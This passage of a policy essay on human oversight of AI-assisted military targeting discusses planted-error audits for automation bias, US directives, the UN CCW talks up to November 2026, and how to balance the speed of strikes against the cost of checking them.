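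An average can also hide a serious weakness. If 10 of the 50 errors came from outdated databases, and all 4 approvals were among these, the unit would have approved 40% of that kind of error (with an interval of about 12% to 74%) and none of the other 40. The unit would be right to worry about old data, even though its overall result looks good.

The audit also needs correct nominations, because officers who reject everything would score a perfect 0%. A unit that ignored the evidence and approved 8% of all nominations at random would, on average, match the result of the unit in the example. Suppose the exercise also contains 200 correct nominations. Officers who approve 180 of these and 4 of the 50 wrong ones can clearly tell the two apart. If they approve only 16 of the 200, their approval rate is 8% for both kinds, so they aren't distinguishing between them.

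More planted errors would narrow the interval. If officers approved 16 out of 200, the rate would still be 8%, but the interval would shrink to about 5% to 13%. The unit could collect those cases over several exercises, as long as its software and staff stayed much the same. It would have to keep planted nominations well away from live operations, where someone could mistakenly launch a missile at one.

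### What the rules demand

None of the main rules requires an audit like this. Under Directive 3000.09, designers of American autonomous weapons must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no fixed meaning. The Department of Defense also requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to act with appropriate care, and the weapons to have performed well under realistic conditions. Testers could interpret that last requirement strictly and assess the crew as well as the machine, or leniently and accept a working override button that nobody has time to press.

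The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also leaves out much of the software that now helps to choose targets. Its scope clause excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A program that ranks buildings for an officer to approve may fall under this exclusion, although the laws of war still bind the officer.

The January 2023 text of the directive may not last. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. The aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect people if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

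The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This is potentially stronger than the directive because it covers what people do as well as what the design allows. But it repeats the directive's vague phrase, and the draft is still far from becoming law.

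The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched, covers more kinds of software. Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Russia and China had not. The declaration says states should train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". This would apply to an officer who approves nominations from a decision-support system. However, the declaration isn't legally binding, and training can't give that officer more time or a more recent photograph.

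UN talks on autonomous weapons have also addressed automation bias. A group of government experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its May 2025 draft called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as much as possible. The December version, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), uses "prevent and mitigate" instead. The new wording puts more weight on acting before errors happen but no longer explicitly mentions detecting them, as a planted-error audit does. The December draft also called for realistic testing and for training the responsible chain of command as well as operators.

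Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the clause on automation bias and asked states to discuss where the problem arises and what would prevent it. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the references to bias. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought major changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The December wording is therefore a guide to what the experts had discussed but not to what they finally agreed.

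Even a strong clause would miss many of the cases that raise doubts about human approval, because the text covers only autonomous weapons. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained that a weapon can fall outside the definition if personnel pick out the particular enemy formation it attacks, but falls inside if they name only a category of target and the weapon finds the members itself. Software that recommends a building for a person to approve doesn't obviously fit the definition.

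States also disagree about what the agreed text requires. Turkey said the text's references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct human control. Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of control and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Like Arkin, it argued that autonomous weapons have big advantages for meeting the aims of humanitarian law.

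The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* (Yeni Şafak) reports that the conference chose "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Most countries supported a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed it. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

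Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on a rule book. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador told reporters (*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) attributes the weaker outcome to Russia's opposition. The talks could still produce a treaty, but armed forces will have to decide for themselves how to check machine outputs until at least 2028.

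Some officers are trying to work out the details themselves. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army professional-development website, offers five draft procedures for units that use AI in targeting, because formal doctrine hasn't yet supplied them. A unit could adopt and test such procedures long before diplomats agree on a definition.

### Speed and the cost of checking

Orders to move faster may undo these measures. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for the Pentagon to deploy leading commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't fully do what its users intend. Replacing models frequently also makes audits harder. If a unit spent a year testing its officers with 200 planted errors, half of those tests might involve software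 it no longer used. The unit would need at least a short new audit after every major change.

The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 states that the pace of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to the text that NDTV quotes. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-assisted decisions but doesn't provide them.

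Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm had already called for steps to counter cognitive bias in targeting. But the plan needs people to carry it out, and US Central Command had only one person left on its civilian-harm team when the Iran war began.

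Commanders can reasonably object that checks can also lead to deaths. Suppose software identifies a missile launcher that may be about to fire, and its label is 95% likely to be right. A five-minute check gives a real launcher a 20% chance of firing first and killing ten people, so the delay causes 1.9 deaths on average. If the label is wrong, a strike would kill ten civilians, and the check would prevent half of such mistakes. The check therefore prevents 0.25 deaths on average, far fewer than the delay causes.

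If the target is a storage building that will still be there tomorrow, and no one is harmed by waiting, the same check still saves 0.25 lives per strike, or 25 over 100 strikes. The objection from speed therefore justifies skipping some checks, but not setting one pace for every target. A force could vary its checks according to how much time it has and whether it can undo the action.

| | Can stop or undo the action | Cannot undo the action |
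| --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds or minutes | Jam a suspicious drone, then review the decision | Limit automatic missile defence beforehand, and practise on false alarms |
| Hours or days | Trace the evidence before boarding a ship, and again before using force | Before bombing a building, get an independent judgment and fresh data, and let any reviewer hold the strike |

An obvious weakness of this arrangement is that a commander in a hurry can call every target urgent. Actions that seem reversible also may not be. A boarding party can turn back only if nobody has started shooting, and jamming a drone that turns out to be an ally's may leave the unit flying it blind. A force would need to define in writing beforehand what counts as urgent, and make commanders record their reason whenever they skip a check. The exemption should expire after a few hours unless the commander renews it.

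In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) proposes post-operation reports on where AI worked or failed, and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. The boards could also examine a random sample of urgent strikes that seemed to go well. If many of those targets hadn't moved for days, the commander had time to check them.
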